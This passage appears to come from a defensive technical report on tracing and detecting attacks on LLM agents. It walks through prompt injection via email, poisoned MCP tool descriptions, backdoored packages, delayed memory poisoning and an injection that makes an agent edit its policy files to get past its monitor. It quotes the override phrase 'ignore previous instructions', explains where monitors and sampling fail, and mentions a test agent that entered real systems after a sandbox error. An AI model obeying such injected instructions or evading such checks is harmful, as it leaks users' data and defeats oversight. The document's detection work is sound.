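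Default traces also omit a poisoned tool's description if the session never calls that tool. A span may include the description of the tool the agent ran, but OpenTelemetry advises against recording the full list of available tools by default because the list can be large. A fingerprint of the whole list would take only a few dozen bytes and show when any description changed.

Neither the agent span nor the tool span has a standard field for a policy decision, an approver or a credential, so a company has to add its own. A June 2026 change to the specification may make this easier. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) describes attributes that a program attaches once to a task and that every record from the task inherits. These attributes would work well for a session or credential identifier once the software libraries support them.

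OpenTelemetry has graduated, reaching the highest maturity level at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (InfoQ, 2026). Its conventions for generative AI are less settled. Both pages list their status as "Development", and the project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). That repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on a vendor's blog (Wang, 2026).

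A detection rule that searches for an old field name misses records that use the new one. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep the old names as the default and let users switch to the new ones. Two programs in the same company can therefore use different names for the same field. A team should record which version each program uses and inspect some raw records before relying on a rule.

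### From the agent to the central security log

The client and the gateway usually send their spans to a collector, a program that receives telemetry, edits or filters it, and forwards it to one or more destinations. One destination can be the central security log, where detection rules run. The mail server, the identity provider and the ledger often send their logs directly to the security log. The rules can then join these sources on the shared identifiers.

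Records can be lost before they are stored. A client normally sends a span after the operation ends, so a process that crashes midway may leave no record of the call. The gateway can avoid this by logging each call before forwarding it. Collectors also queue records while a destination is busy, and the queue can overflow. Datadog notes that a software change reversed the default overflow behaviour and that much of the advice online is still wrong about it. A security team should set this behaviour explicitly.

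Attackers can also target the collector, because an agent's telemetry can include text from outsiders. In June 2026, developers filed a batch of issues about injection and the exhaustion of memory or other resources in several OpenTelemetry components. Datadog recommends reviewing these issues wherever untrusted data can reach the collector. That applies to an agent that reads outside email and logs its content.

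### Following an action into the operating system

When an agent is allowed to start processes or edit files, one tool call can lead to scripts and background processes that never appear in the application trace, as *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out. On Linux, operators can observe them with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file.

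Delayed attacks are especially hard to trace. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to write a malicious script and add it to cron, the Linux service that runs commands at set times. An hour later, after the agent has exited, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. The application trace may include the script and the schedule, but not the later connection. A conventional kernel monitor can record the connection and may link it to the agent's process, but not to the model interaction that caused it.

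Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, set out to join the two ends. Their system works in these steps:

1. eBPF programs copy the agent's messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption. The agent's own code needs no changes.
2. When keywords identify a new prompt, the kernel program assigns a number to it and labels the thread that sent it.
3. Any process that the labelled process starts inherits the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the label attaches to the kernel's record of that file.
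4. When another process opens the file, even days later, it receives the label. Its network connections then carry the label too.

In the cron attack, the label passes from the prompt to the script, then to the process that cron starts, and then to the connection. An analyst who finds the connection can use its label to look up the original prompt.

Labels can also spread too far. A nightly backup program that opened a file the agent had written would pick up the agent's label, and its ordinary traffic might look like the agent's. AgentLoupe limits this by giving every new prompt a new number and storing a link to the old one instead of merging the two. Users can also set an expiry time or exclude known sources of noise.

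Bao and colleagues measured the overhead on one machine running Claude Code, with five runs of each task. They compared AgentLoupe with AgentSight, an earlier eBPF tool that links model replies to system events afterwards, using process ancestry, timing and matching text.

| Task | Time without tracing | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label spreading | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 167.1 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
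| Writing code | 100.4 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling code | 23.0 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

The negative value suggests that small differences between the tools are partly noise. A slowdown of 4% to 8% is probably acceptable for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but the tests used short tasks on a machine running little else.

There is no comparable figure for accuracy. AgentLoupe recovered the whole chain in the cron attack and in a second case, where one session wrote a hostile instruction into a file and a later session obeyed it. Two successes are too few to show how often the system misses a link or invents one, and Bao and colleagues describe both error rates as "unquantified". They also report confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90 for the two cases, but a language model assigned those after reviewing the traces, and they don't measure accuracy. The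 review step adds a risk, because hostile text in the trace also reaches the reviewing model.

The claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks is plausible, because AgentSight follows only the agent's own process tree. In the cron attack, a long delay also keeps it from matching events by time. The claim rests on AgentSight's design, since Bao and colleagues leave a side-by-side test for future work.

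*Agent-Warden* tracks the links between processes and files and can store them in two ways. On older kernels, it uses a table indexed by process number. On newer kernels, it can attach the information to the kernel's own record of each process, which should reduce the risk of confusing two processes when Linux reuses a number. OpenTelemetry has a general eBPF tool, which reached version 1.0.0 on 30 October 2026 according to OpenTelemetry (2026). It can record calls to generative AI services without code changes, but OpenTelemetry warns that it can't derive business events or other details known only inside the application. The name of the person who approved a payment would be one such detail.

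Kernel tracing would add little for the hypothetical accounts agent, because that agent has no tool for running commands. Even for agents that have one, the labels don't extend beyond the machine. If an agent created a forwarding rule in a cloud mail service, the service would forward later messages from its own servers. An analyst would need the mail service's audit log and a rule identifier in the agent's trace to link the forwarding to the agent, as AgentLoupe does for cron jobs.

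### Can a control at one layer detect an attack at another?

The Layered Attack Surface Model in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside suppliers, and governance. A theorem in the survey states that a control at one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack localised at another.

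This is easy to prove in the narrow case where an attack changes nothing in the data that the monitor reads. If the monitor raises an alert in a share *a* of ordinary sessions and a share *d* of attacked ones, then *d* = *a*, because it can't tell the two kinds of session apart. With the accounts agent, such a monitor that flags 1% of all sessions would raise about 3,650 alerts a year and flag about two of the 180 hostile sessions, the same as random selection.

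The earlier example of a medical agent with a false patient record comes close to this case, because the agent's tool calls look the same whether the record is true or false.

However, it doesn't follow that a defence at one component "cannot detect an attack routed through another", as the survey's introduction claims. The sample trace is a counterexample. The attack enters through an email and passes the filter, but it also changes the ledger queries and the recipient of the outgoing mail, so a monitor at the gateway or the mail server could detect it without reading the email. Most attackers who want to steal data through a tool have to change something at the tool layer, so the attack doesn't stay in the layer where it began.

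Chu's example of delayed memory poisoning is a better argument for joining records. A document the agent reads during a web search corrupts its memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, with no visible anomaly at either moment. AgentLoupe's second case has a similar structure, and the link between the two sessions made the attack traceable. But Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions, so a company has no published detection rate to use for this type of attack.

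The theorem is most useful for checking each row of the risk register. For every proposed signal, someone should be able to name a value in its data source that the attack would change. If nobody can, the signal will not work, even if the log is complete.

### Volume and sampling

InfoQ reports that agents produce far more telemetry than traditional applications. This is mainly a problem for companies with many agents. If each session of the invented accounts agent makes five model calls with 80 kilobytes of text each, the full text takes up 400 megabytes a day, or 146 gigabytes a year. That is cheap to store, but a company with 1,000 such agents would have 146 terabytes. Much of it would be repetition, since each model call resends most of the earlier text, so storing each piece of content only once would reduce the total considerably.

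Keeping a random sample of traces is a bad way to find rare attacks, though engineers who monitor performance often do it because a small sample is enough to estimate an average response time. If the accounts agent kept 5% of its traces, it would have a 54% chance of keeping at least one of a campaign's 15 attempts, but only a 5% chance of keeping the one that succeeded. If 2% of the 12 campaigns a year end in a hijack, as assumed earlier, the company faces about 0.24 hijacks a year and would keep the trace of a successful attempt about once every 83 years.

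Sampling separately at the client and the gateway is even worse. If each kept a random 5%, both halves of a trace would be kept only 0.25% of the time. The client and gateway should at least make the same choice for the same trace identifier.

A better method is tail sampling, which waits until the task ends before deciding whether to keep its trace. A decision at the start can't use the destination of an email that the agent hasn't written yet. With tail sampling, the collector can keep every trace with a blocked call or a new outside address, plus a small share of the rest. But tail sampling still fails for delayed attacks. A session in March that saves a poisoned note may look ordinary, and the collector would discard its trace months before the note does any harm.

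The safest compromise is to keep a short record of every session, with all identifiers and destinations but without the full text. At 10 kilobytes per session, these records would take up less than four gigabytes a year for the accounts agent. A stricter policy can then apply to the full text.

Summaries can lose rare events too. Datadog describes a new collector component that removes labels from a metric when it has too many distinct values. This protects the monitoring system from overload, but it might remove a rare value such as a new recipient address.

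### Personal data, secrets and retention

The accounts agent's prompts contain suppliers' names, bank details and correspondence. A complete log copies all this into a system that more people may be able to read. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs and telemetry among the places where data can leak, and note that logs and telemetry aren't covered by other protections, such as access controls on retrieved documents. The attackers they plan for include insiders who abuse their access to logs.

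By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record prompts and replies. It can also record them in the spans, or store them elsewhere and put a reference in the span. It recommends external storage for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes. With external storage, an analyst could run detection rules on the spans and ask for access to the text only when investigating an alert. The company could also delete one supplier's correspondence without breaking the rest of the trace.

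OpenTelemetry advises uploading text to external storage even when sampling drops the span. Since the span is supposed to hold the reference to that text, this could leave stored text that nobody can connect to a session. The OpenTelemetry page also doesn't define a common format for the reference yet.

Passwords and access keys should never enter the log, so the client should remove them before sending anything. An ordinary hash is not enough to hide short values, because someone with the log could hash every possible eight-digit account number and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays outside the log, and analysts can still see when the same account number appears in two sessions.

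Redaction also removes evidence useful for detection. If a filter removes everything that looks like an account number, an analyst can't confirm that an outgoing message contained one. Replacing each value with its type and a keyed fingerprint would preserve some of that evidence.

How long to keep records depends partly on how long the agent keeps its memories. Suppose the accounts agent saves a poisoned note and acts on it 101 days later. If the company deletes logs after 90 days, it can see the theft but not the email that caused it. The company should therefore keep the short record of each memory write for at least the lifetime of the memory plus the time an investigation might take. It can delete the full text of unrelated sessions much earlier.

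### Protecting the log from tampering

The agent's credentials should let it add records to the log but not change or delete them, and the agent and the central log should have different administrators. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separating duties in this way to limit abuse by insiders, who may have legitimate access to several systems.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each record is stored with a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous record's fingerprint:

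hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and the fingerprints of all later records. An attacker who controls the whole file could recalculate them all, so the logging system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate machine. Anyone can then check the file against the saved fingerprint.

The chain can't show that a record was true when the client wrote it, or reveal an event the client never logged. Comparing independent sources helps with both problems, because an attacker would have to falsify the client's record and the mail server's in the same way. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists stronger assurance for traces as another open challenge.

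### Tools that bypass the gateway

The gateway can record only the calls that pass through it. Agents on employees' laptops often have a built-in command line, and a Model Context Protocol server can run as a local process on the same machine and exchange messages with the agent without using the network. An agent could delete files through either route without the gateway logging it.

The best prevention is to give the agent's machine no route to anything valuable except through the gateway. If only the gateway holds the ledger and mail credentials, and the network blocks direct connections to both systems, a local tool can't bypass the gateway to reach them. This is practical for the accounts agent, which has a few fixed tasks. It is much harder for a coding agent, which must run commands on its user's machine to be useful, so kernel tracing is worthwhile there.

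Where prevention is incomplete, the company can compare logs. If the mail server logged 412 messages sent from the agent's account in a day and the gateway logged 409, either three messages took another route or the gateway lost three records. Either is worth investigating. This comparison works only if the service keeps its own log. A local tool that only reads and changes files may leave no trace outside the kernel.

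## Signals that hostile content, tools or memory got past a control

Once the logs share identifiers, a security team can write rules that combine records from several systems. The relevant records depend on how the attack gets in. A hostile email usually affects one task, a tampered tool affects every task that lists it, and a poisoned memory entry may do nothing for months. These differences also determine whether an alert can arrive before the harm.

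### Filters, markers and training

The main controls against injected instructions are filters, markers around outside content, and model training. Markers and training leave no record when they fail, and a filter logs the attacks it misses as harmless, so evidence of a failure has to come from what the model does next.

A filter's benchmark score is a poor guide to how often it will fail. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 filters on tool outputs from two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code. Liu first ran the agent benchmarks' correct tool calls without a language model, which gave a set of harmless outputs, then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. Any output that changed counted as injected. Four of the filters performed like this:

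| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught on BIPIA | Attacks caught on AgentDojo | Attacks caught on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The second column uses each filter's default threshold. The others use the threshold at which the filter flags 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. On AgentDojo, it gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool output that said only "Password updated."

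The filters ranked similarly on false alarms in both agent benchmarks, but their ranking on attacks caught differed. A company can therefore learn something about false alarms from someone else's test, but it should measure missed attacks on its own mail. It could replay ordinary supplier emails with attacks planted in them, as Liu did with tool outputs. Liu used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts to these filters would probably get past them more often.

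### Comparing the task with the action

Task-action comparison looks for a tool call that the user's request does not explain. It usually works like this:

1. Record the request before the agent reads any outside content.
2. Note the tool and arguments of each call the model proposes.
3. Decide whether the call is a plausible step towards the request. A fixed list, a classifier or a second language model can do this.
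4. If the call is not plausible, search the trace for outside content that could have prompted it. This helps separate an injection from an ordinary mistake.

The comparison has to use the agent's tool calls rather than its reply, because a hijacked agent often hides the attack from the user. In the invented trace of the accounts agent, a supplier asked about one invoice, but the model requested bank details for 25 suppliers. The filter had already passed the incoming email as clean, so this query is a sign that the filter failed. The query came 12 seconds before the outgoing email, so a comparison at the policy enforcement point could have prevented the theft, while the same comparison in an hourly log search would only have reported it.

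*AgentTracer* (2026) measures how often such a comparison raises false alarms. The system builds a graph that links the agent's decisions to its actions, then labels each link as aligned or misaligned with the user's intent. In 100 logs without any injection, it labelled 38 of 394 links as misaligned. A manual review found that the agent had strayed from its task in 25 of these. The other 13 were errors, which gives a false-positive rate of 3.52% on the 369 legitimate links.

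As attack alerts, all 38 are false alarms. At that rate, the hypothetical accounts agent would trigger 380 alerts a day from its 1,000 sessions, although it has only 180 hostile sessions a year. *AgentTracer* reduces the problem by attributing an odd action to injection only if it can trace the action back to an outside source. The test on harmless logs left out that step, so it doesn't show how many alerts would remain. The step would help the accounts agent less than most agents, because all its sessions start with an outside email.

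That email raises a more basic problem. In most published tests, a trusted user makes the request and the attacker controls something the agent reads later. The accounts agent takes requests from outsiders, so an attacker can simply ask for the bank details, and the resulting query would match the request. The company therefore has to check each call against its own list of permitted tasks. For example, an invoice enquiry might allow one query for that invoice and one reply to the supplier's address on file.

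A second agent can provide the expected actions when a fixed list is too rigid. In *AttriGuard* (2026), a judge compares each proposed action with those of a "shadow agent" and must allow any close match, even if the action makes no sense for the task. The judge also allows reasonable alternative steps, because two runs of an agent can differ even without an attack. The shadow agent must be kept safe from the injection, because if the same text hijacks both agents, their actions will match and the judge will approve the attack.

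A language model can also compare the user's request with incoming content. Liu gave two models the request and one tool output, and asked them whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false alarm rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best filters. This check can run before the agent acts, but it isn't fully independent of the filter because both read the same text.

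Task-action comparison is weakest when the attacker alters the requested task instead of adding a new one. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and a hostile document changes the account number, the payment tool is still the right tool to call, so a rule has to examine the call's arguments to catch the attack. An agent can complete the user's task and achieve the attacker's goal in the same run, so a completed task is not evidence that the agent was safe. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, scores the two separately for this reason.

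### Copied arguments and instructions in data fields

An argument copied from outside content is suspicious only if its value matters to security. The accounts agent, for example, must copy invoice numbers from suppliers' emails to do its job. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) calls an argument "authority-bearing" if its value can change the target of an action, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. This includes a recipient or bank account but not a page number.

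For the accounts agent, the task and argument checks could form one rule:

```
when the model proposes a tool call:
    if the call is not on the list for this task:
        hold the call and alert
    if a recipient, bank account or web address in the call
       appears in outside content
       and is not in the company's own records:
        hold the call and alert
```

False alarms usually come from suppliers that really have changed their address or bank. These changes are worth confirming by phone anyway, because a fraudster would send the same message. Like the outbound rule, this rule misses an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox. Simple text matching also misses a value that the hijacked model has encoded or put together from several pieces.

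trackr.live's *Tool-Call Divergence*, an unsigned blog post for security teams, recommends a simpler rule, which raises an alert when an agent uses a sensitive tool after reading untrusted content. The post predicts fewer than ten alerts a day in a 200-person company after tuning, but gives no data to support this. Its main false alarm is a user who asks the agent to summarise a web page and email the result. The accounts agent reads outside mail and sends a reply in every ordinary session, so the rule would raise 1,000 alerts a day.

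A rule can also flag instructions in fields that should hold data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of imperative text in a true-or-false field. A program can check such a field without a language model, and false alarms should be rare as long as the tool's output format stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also suggest counting invisible characters and comparing the raw text with its standard Unicode form, which can expose words disguised to get past a filter.

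These format checks are much less useful for the body of an email, where almost any sentence is allowed. Suppliers often write "please send the payment today", for example. Searching for well-known attack phrases gives fewer false alarms, but it misses attacks worded differently. Splunk's published rule *MCP Prompt Injection* searches tool traffic for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Splunk lists security tests, training material and conversations about prompt injection among the rule's false alarms.

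The Splunk rule is off by default. Once enabled, it runs every hour on records at least ten minutes old. The hypothetical theft took 20 seconds, so the rule could report it only after the mail had gone.

The same checks can run inline, before the agent acts, or later on the logs. *Tool-Call Divergence* advises against running them inline because someone will switch them off as soon as they slow the agent down. That may be right for a chat assistant, but the accounts agent can hold its outgoing mail and large ledger queries while a check runs, since a supplier won't notice if an email reply takes three more seconds. For the agent's other actions, checking the logs later is enough.

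### A poisoned tool description

Microsoft describes a rug pull in an account published on 30 June 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026). The account describes an attack pattern and names no victim, but Microsoft says such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents.

A finance team builds an agent to help with supplier invoices. One of its tools is an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The head of the service approves it without a separate security review. Later, a developer updates the server. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description the model reads now contains a hidden instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next bank check, supposedly to help detect fraud.

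The agent picks up the new description automatically. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends a summary of them with the bank check. The server returns a normal-looking answer and passes the data to the attacker. Microsoft warns that a default configuration may raise no alert, because the agent has permission to read the invoices and the server is on the approved list.

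At least two signals were available. The description changed before anyone used it, so comparing it with the approved text would have warned the company before any harm. The bank check also contained an extra parameter, and Mooney's *MCP security risks* lists new parameters in calls to a trusted tool as a possible sign of a rug pull. That second signal comes before the harm only if the gateway can hold the call.

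### Fingerprinting the tool's definition

The company can detect a changed definition by storing a hash of the approved one. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* proposes hashing the name, description and input schema together. The input schema specifies which arguments the tool accepts. A version of the rule that also withholds the changed tool looks like this:

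```
at approval, for each tool:
    put the schema's keys in a standard order
    store hash(name, description, schema) and the server's version

at every later listing, for each tool:
    if the hash differs from the stored one:
        hide the tool from the model
        if the server's version also changed: send to the approval queue
        otherwise: alert the security analyst
```

Most false alarms come from ordinary updates. Developers often change a server's descriptions while building it, so test servers should have a separate log. The same schema can also produce different hashes if its keys are not in a standard order.

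Version changes can go to a queue so that they don't wake an analyst at night. But the server reports its own version number, so an attacker can raise it when changing the tool's description. The tool should therefore stay hidden until someone has compared the old and new descriptions.

Ameur and colleagues measured how much work this would create by comparing successive releases of 39 public MCP servers (604 releases from January 2025 to September 2026). Hashing the whole definition would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, 807 of them for changes to only a description or title. Third-party servers averaged about eight approvals per update, while official servers averaged one every three updates. Reviewing all of an update's changes together makes this less tedious, but at eight tools per update the reviewer may start approving without reading.

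Their own rule, SchemaCaps, would have cut the total to 645 by ignoring changes that give the agent no new power. If S is the set of arguments that the approved schema accepts and S′ is the set after the update, the user has to approve the tool again unless

S′ ⊆ S

The rule treats an omitted argument as having its default value, since a new default can change what an old call does. In one update, the tool Desktop Commander added an argument called "shell", which chooses the program that runs a command, and accepted any value for it. All earlier calls still worked, but a company that had restricted commands for one shell could no longer be sure what another shell would do with them. SchemaCaps requires a new approval for this change.

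SchemaCaps would miss the attack Microsoft reported because it ignores descriptions. Ameur and colleagues exclude injection through descriptions from their threat model. A company could combine the two checks by reviewing every new description and every wider schema. On the same releases, that would have required at least about 1,450 approvals, saving roughly a quarter of the work. This seems better than requiring 645 approvals and missing a known method of attack.

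Few clients make this comparison. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP products and found none that required a new approval when a tool's schema widened, though they could not determine how two of them behaved. Vercel's AI SDK has an optional check that reports any change. The scanner mcp-scan hashed descriptions, but not schemas, until its developers removed the feature. Most companies would have to add the check at their own gateway.

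The gateway should also compare the definition just before it runs a call, because a tool can change while the call waits for approval. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) had a model prepare a call to an artificial tool, then changed the tool's default recipient before granting permission. In all 12 such trials, the waiting call went to the new recipient.

### Changes that leave the definition alone

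A matching hash shows that the server describes the tool as it did before, but not that the tool still behaves the same way. Kim and Kang found two releases of a Git server with the same relevant definition, but when given the same call, the older one created a file and the newer one refused. Two releases of the database server DBHub also differed, with the older one changing data even in read-only mode. In both cases the newer release was safer, so a company that rolled back an update would lose that protection without any change in the hash.

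Pinning a tool's version guards only against changes in the code the pin covers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 public servers over 11 weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses although their version numbers stayed the same, and three of those changed after a reinstall. These changes could all be harmless, since a tool can depend on an online service that changes independently.

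ProbeID is a way to detect such changes. When a tool is approved, a program sends it a large set of test calls and stores the answers. Later, the program repeats a secret sample of those calls and compares the new answers with the old. In a test with an agent on 16 tasks, this reduced the number affected by a switched tool from 15 to 9. The check always misses a change that none of the test calls triggers. It also can't detect a tool that steals data but still gives the right answer.

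A confirmed attack from September 2025 worked that way. An npm package called postmark-mcp let agents send mail through the Postmark email service. Postmark says it had no connection with the package, and that the attacker built trust over 15 versions before adding a back door in version 1.0.16. Koi, the security company that found the back door, reports that one added line sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker. The package had 1,643 downloads before its developer deleted it, according to The Hacker News (2025), but that total doesn't show how many people used the malicious version.

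Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the added line changed the tool's name, description or schema, so the hash would have stayed the same. Before installation, a careful reviewer might have noticed that Postmark was not the publisher. After installation, the best signal was the difference between the mail the agent asked to send and the mail that went out. A company can test for it with this rule:

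```
for each sent message:
    if the mail service lists a recipient
       who is not in the agent's tool call:
        suspend the tool and alert
```

The usual false alarms are mailing lists and automatic copies to a company archive, which the company can list in advance. The alert comes after the first email is stolen, but it can prevent later thefts. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions &gt;=1.0.16* (2025) advises affected users to search their mail logs for blind copies to the attacker's domain. That search works only once someone else has identified the domain.

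The next table summarises which checks would catch each change. The entries for test calls are inferences from how ProbeID works.

| What changed | Hash of the definition | Repeated test calls | Record of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (Microsoft's account) | Catches it | Miss it, because the answers look normal | Shows invoice data in the bank check |
| New "shell" argument (Desktop Commander) | Catches it | Probably miss it, because old calls still work | Shows it once the agent uses the argument |
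| Handling of one argument (Git server) | Misses it | Catch it if a test uses that argument | Shows an unexpected file |
| Hidden copy of each email (postmark-mcp) | Misses it | Miss it | Shows an extra recipient |

Hashing the package's code would catch all four changes, but only if the company runs the server itself, because it can't hash code that runs on someone else's computers. The code also changes with every update, so a changed hash shows only that someone should read the new version.

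### Scanning extensions before installation

Some packages do harm before the agent lists any tools. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package that imitated the name of an official database server and sent out the computer's host name as soon as someone installed it. A hash taken at approval would come too late to prevent this, so the company has to scan the package before installation or install it in an isolated environment with no network access.

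Marketplace scanners produce many findings of uncertain value. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) ran a pattern-based scanner on code from public MCP servers and obtained 4,719 findings across 2,183 servers. A finding means that some text or code matched a pattern, which can be a reason to inspect the server but doesn't confirm an attack. The registry in that study keeps no history of tool definitions, so its data can't show whether a tool has changed since its last scan.

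A clean scan also goes out of date. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed descriptions in a registry for 89 days, but it did not observe the live tools, so it recommends no interval for rescanning them. Scanning at every update is a reasonable default for packages. Remote servers can change without an update, so the company has to rely more on comparing definitions and checking effects for them.

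### Writes to memory

A company can protect an agent's memory by restricting what the agent may save, labelling each entry with its origin, and deleting entries after a set time. Write restrictions are difficult because the agent has permission to save notes, so an attacker without direct access to the memory can still get the agent to save a harmful one. Labels fail if the agent summarises an email and the system records the agent as the source. Expiry limits how long an entry can do harm, but an agent that reads an old note and saves it again may restart the time limit.

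A note's label should depend on what the agent read during the session, not on how the note is worded. If the agent has read an outside email, every note it saves in that session should carry the email's identifier. This will label some harmless notes as untrusted, but an attacker can't remove the label by having the model rephrase the text.

The earliest failure signal is a write that follows an untrusted read and should not have passed the write restriction. An alert on every write after an untrusted read would be too broad for the accounts agent. Suppose it saves 50 notes a day, another invented number. All 50 would follow an outside email. The company could narrow the rule to notes that could redirect money or mail, or that apply to more than one supplier:

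```
when the agent saves a note:
    label it with every outside source read in the session
    if it contains a bank account, an address or a general rule:
        hold it for approval

when a later session proposes a tool call:
    if a note from supplier A is in the prompt
       and the task concerns supplier B:
        hold the call and alert
```

The write rule would raise false alarms for real changes of address and for useful general notes, such as one about a public holiday that delays all payments. The later rule might raise false alarms when two suppliers merge or use the same collection agency. It also misses a false note that supplier A plants about itself, so the company still has to check new bank details against a source outside the agent's memory.

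Searching notes for commands would be a weaker check, because an attack can work by getting the agent to treat a false note as fact. The false patient record in the earlier medical example contains no instruction, and neither does a note that gives the wrong account number.

The signal from a memory write can appear long before the harm, because a poisoned entry may need a later event to activate it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates the hidden condition from its trigger. For example, a note in memory might tell the agent to forward certain records when a particular combination of words appears. Months later, an ordinary-looking email can supply those words, possibly from someone with no connection to the note. The filter may find nothing hostile in that email because the hostile instruction is already in memory.

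This also makes it difficult to test a memory entry by running the agent and watching what it does. The trigger could be a date, a tool's name or several turns of conversation, and nobody can try every combination. Matsuoka notes that researchers have built the parts of such attacks in controlled tests. Matsuoka considers a much larger scenario, in which many agents cause destruction together, and had found no public report of the complete sequence as of 5 August 2026. That doesn't rule out smaller thefts through a single agent's memory.

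A later action that traces back to an untrusted note is stronger evidence of an attack than the memory write alone. The alert comes before the harm only if the policy enforcement point can check which notes were in the prompt and hold the call. If those records are joined only in the central log, the alert comes afterwards. An analyst can confirm the link by rerunning the task without the note but with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the analyst also removes the email that triggered the action, a poisoned note may look harmless.

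After confirming an attack, the company should use the origin label to find every note from the same email, including any that the agent later rewrote. Backups may contain the same notes, so the company should search them before restoring the agent's memory.

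## Signals that an agent's permissions are being abused

An attacker can use a hijacked agent only for actions it has permission to take, such as reading records, sending messages or spending money. Several controls limit these permissions without having to recognise hostile text, so they can still work after both the filter and the model have failed. Each control still depends on an assumption, and evidence that the assumption is false usually comes from another system.

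| Control | Assumption that can fail | Signal that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The rights match the task, and nobody else has the credential | The ledger logs a query unrelated to the session's task, or one from an unfamiliar machine |
| Policy enforcement point | Every call passes through it, and the agent can't change its rules | The ledger or mail server logs an action that the enforcement point never allowed |
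| Sandbox (an isolated machine for the agent) | The agent can't reach other networks or the host computer | The network exit or the host's kernel records a connection or file change from inside |
| Outbound allowlist | Approved destinations can't pass data to outsiders | An approved service logs an upload to an account the company doesn't own |
| Human approval | The approver reads and understands the request | A later check finds a harmful action that someone approved |
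| Spending limit | The meter counts every cost, and a restart doesn't reset it | The provider's bill exceeds the metered total |

An agent may be able to change the rules meant to restrict it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes an ordinary coding task in which an injection in a source file makes an agent change a setting and then run a command its monitor would otherwise deny. Any change to the policy files should therefore raise an alert, even without other signs of abuse.

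A sandbox can also fail without an attacker. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, discusses a cybersecurity test of Gemini in which a configuration error gave the agent internet access. The agent entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. A log of connections leaving the test network could have revealed the error at the first connection.

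### The sequence rule

Many thefts consist of three permitted steps: the agent reads untrusted content, reads sensitive data and sends a message to someone new. The hypothetical accounts agent does all three in its normal work. The daily counts here are invented:

| Step | Sessions a day that reach it | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside mail | 1,000 | Every task starts with an email |
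| Then queries the ledger | 900 | Most suppliers ask about an invoice |
| Then writes to a recipient outside the company's records | 4 | A supplier has a new employee or bookkeeper |

An alert on either of the first two steps would fire almost all day. A rule that requires all three raises four alerts a day:

```
at the start of a session:
    outside = false; sensitive = false
when the agent reads content from outside: outside = true
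when the agent reads ledger data: sensitive = true
when the agent proposes a message:
    if outside and sensitive
       and the recipient is not in the company's records:
        hold the message and alert
```

The rule would have held the message in the hypothetical theft described earlier, where the agent sent 25 suppliers' bank details to an unknown address. It would also hold a reply to a supplier's new bookkeeper who asks for a list of unpaid invoices, because the agent takes the same three steps to answer that request.

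The company could reduce false alarms by alerting only when the ledger data belongs to a supplier other than the one who wrote. The bookkeeper would then get an answer immediately, but so would a stranger posing as the bookkeeper. With only four cases a day, it's probably better to keep the broader rule and have someone phone the supplier.

The code ignores the order of the two reads because, if a user asks an agent to open the ledger and then a web page, the ledger data is still in the prompt when the hostile text arrives. The flags should also carry over to any file or memory note the agent saves. Otherwise, an attacker can split the theft between two sessions.

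trackr.live's *Indirect prompt injection in tool-calling agents* leaves out the sensitive read, much like the site's rule described earlier. Its main false alarms come from legitimate work across several systems, such as reading a customer's email, looking up the account and drafting a reply. Automatic retries also produce duplicate alerts, which a team can merge if the session and the fingerprint of the arguments match.

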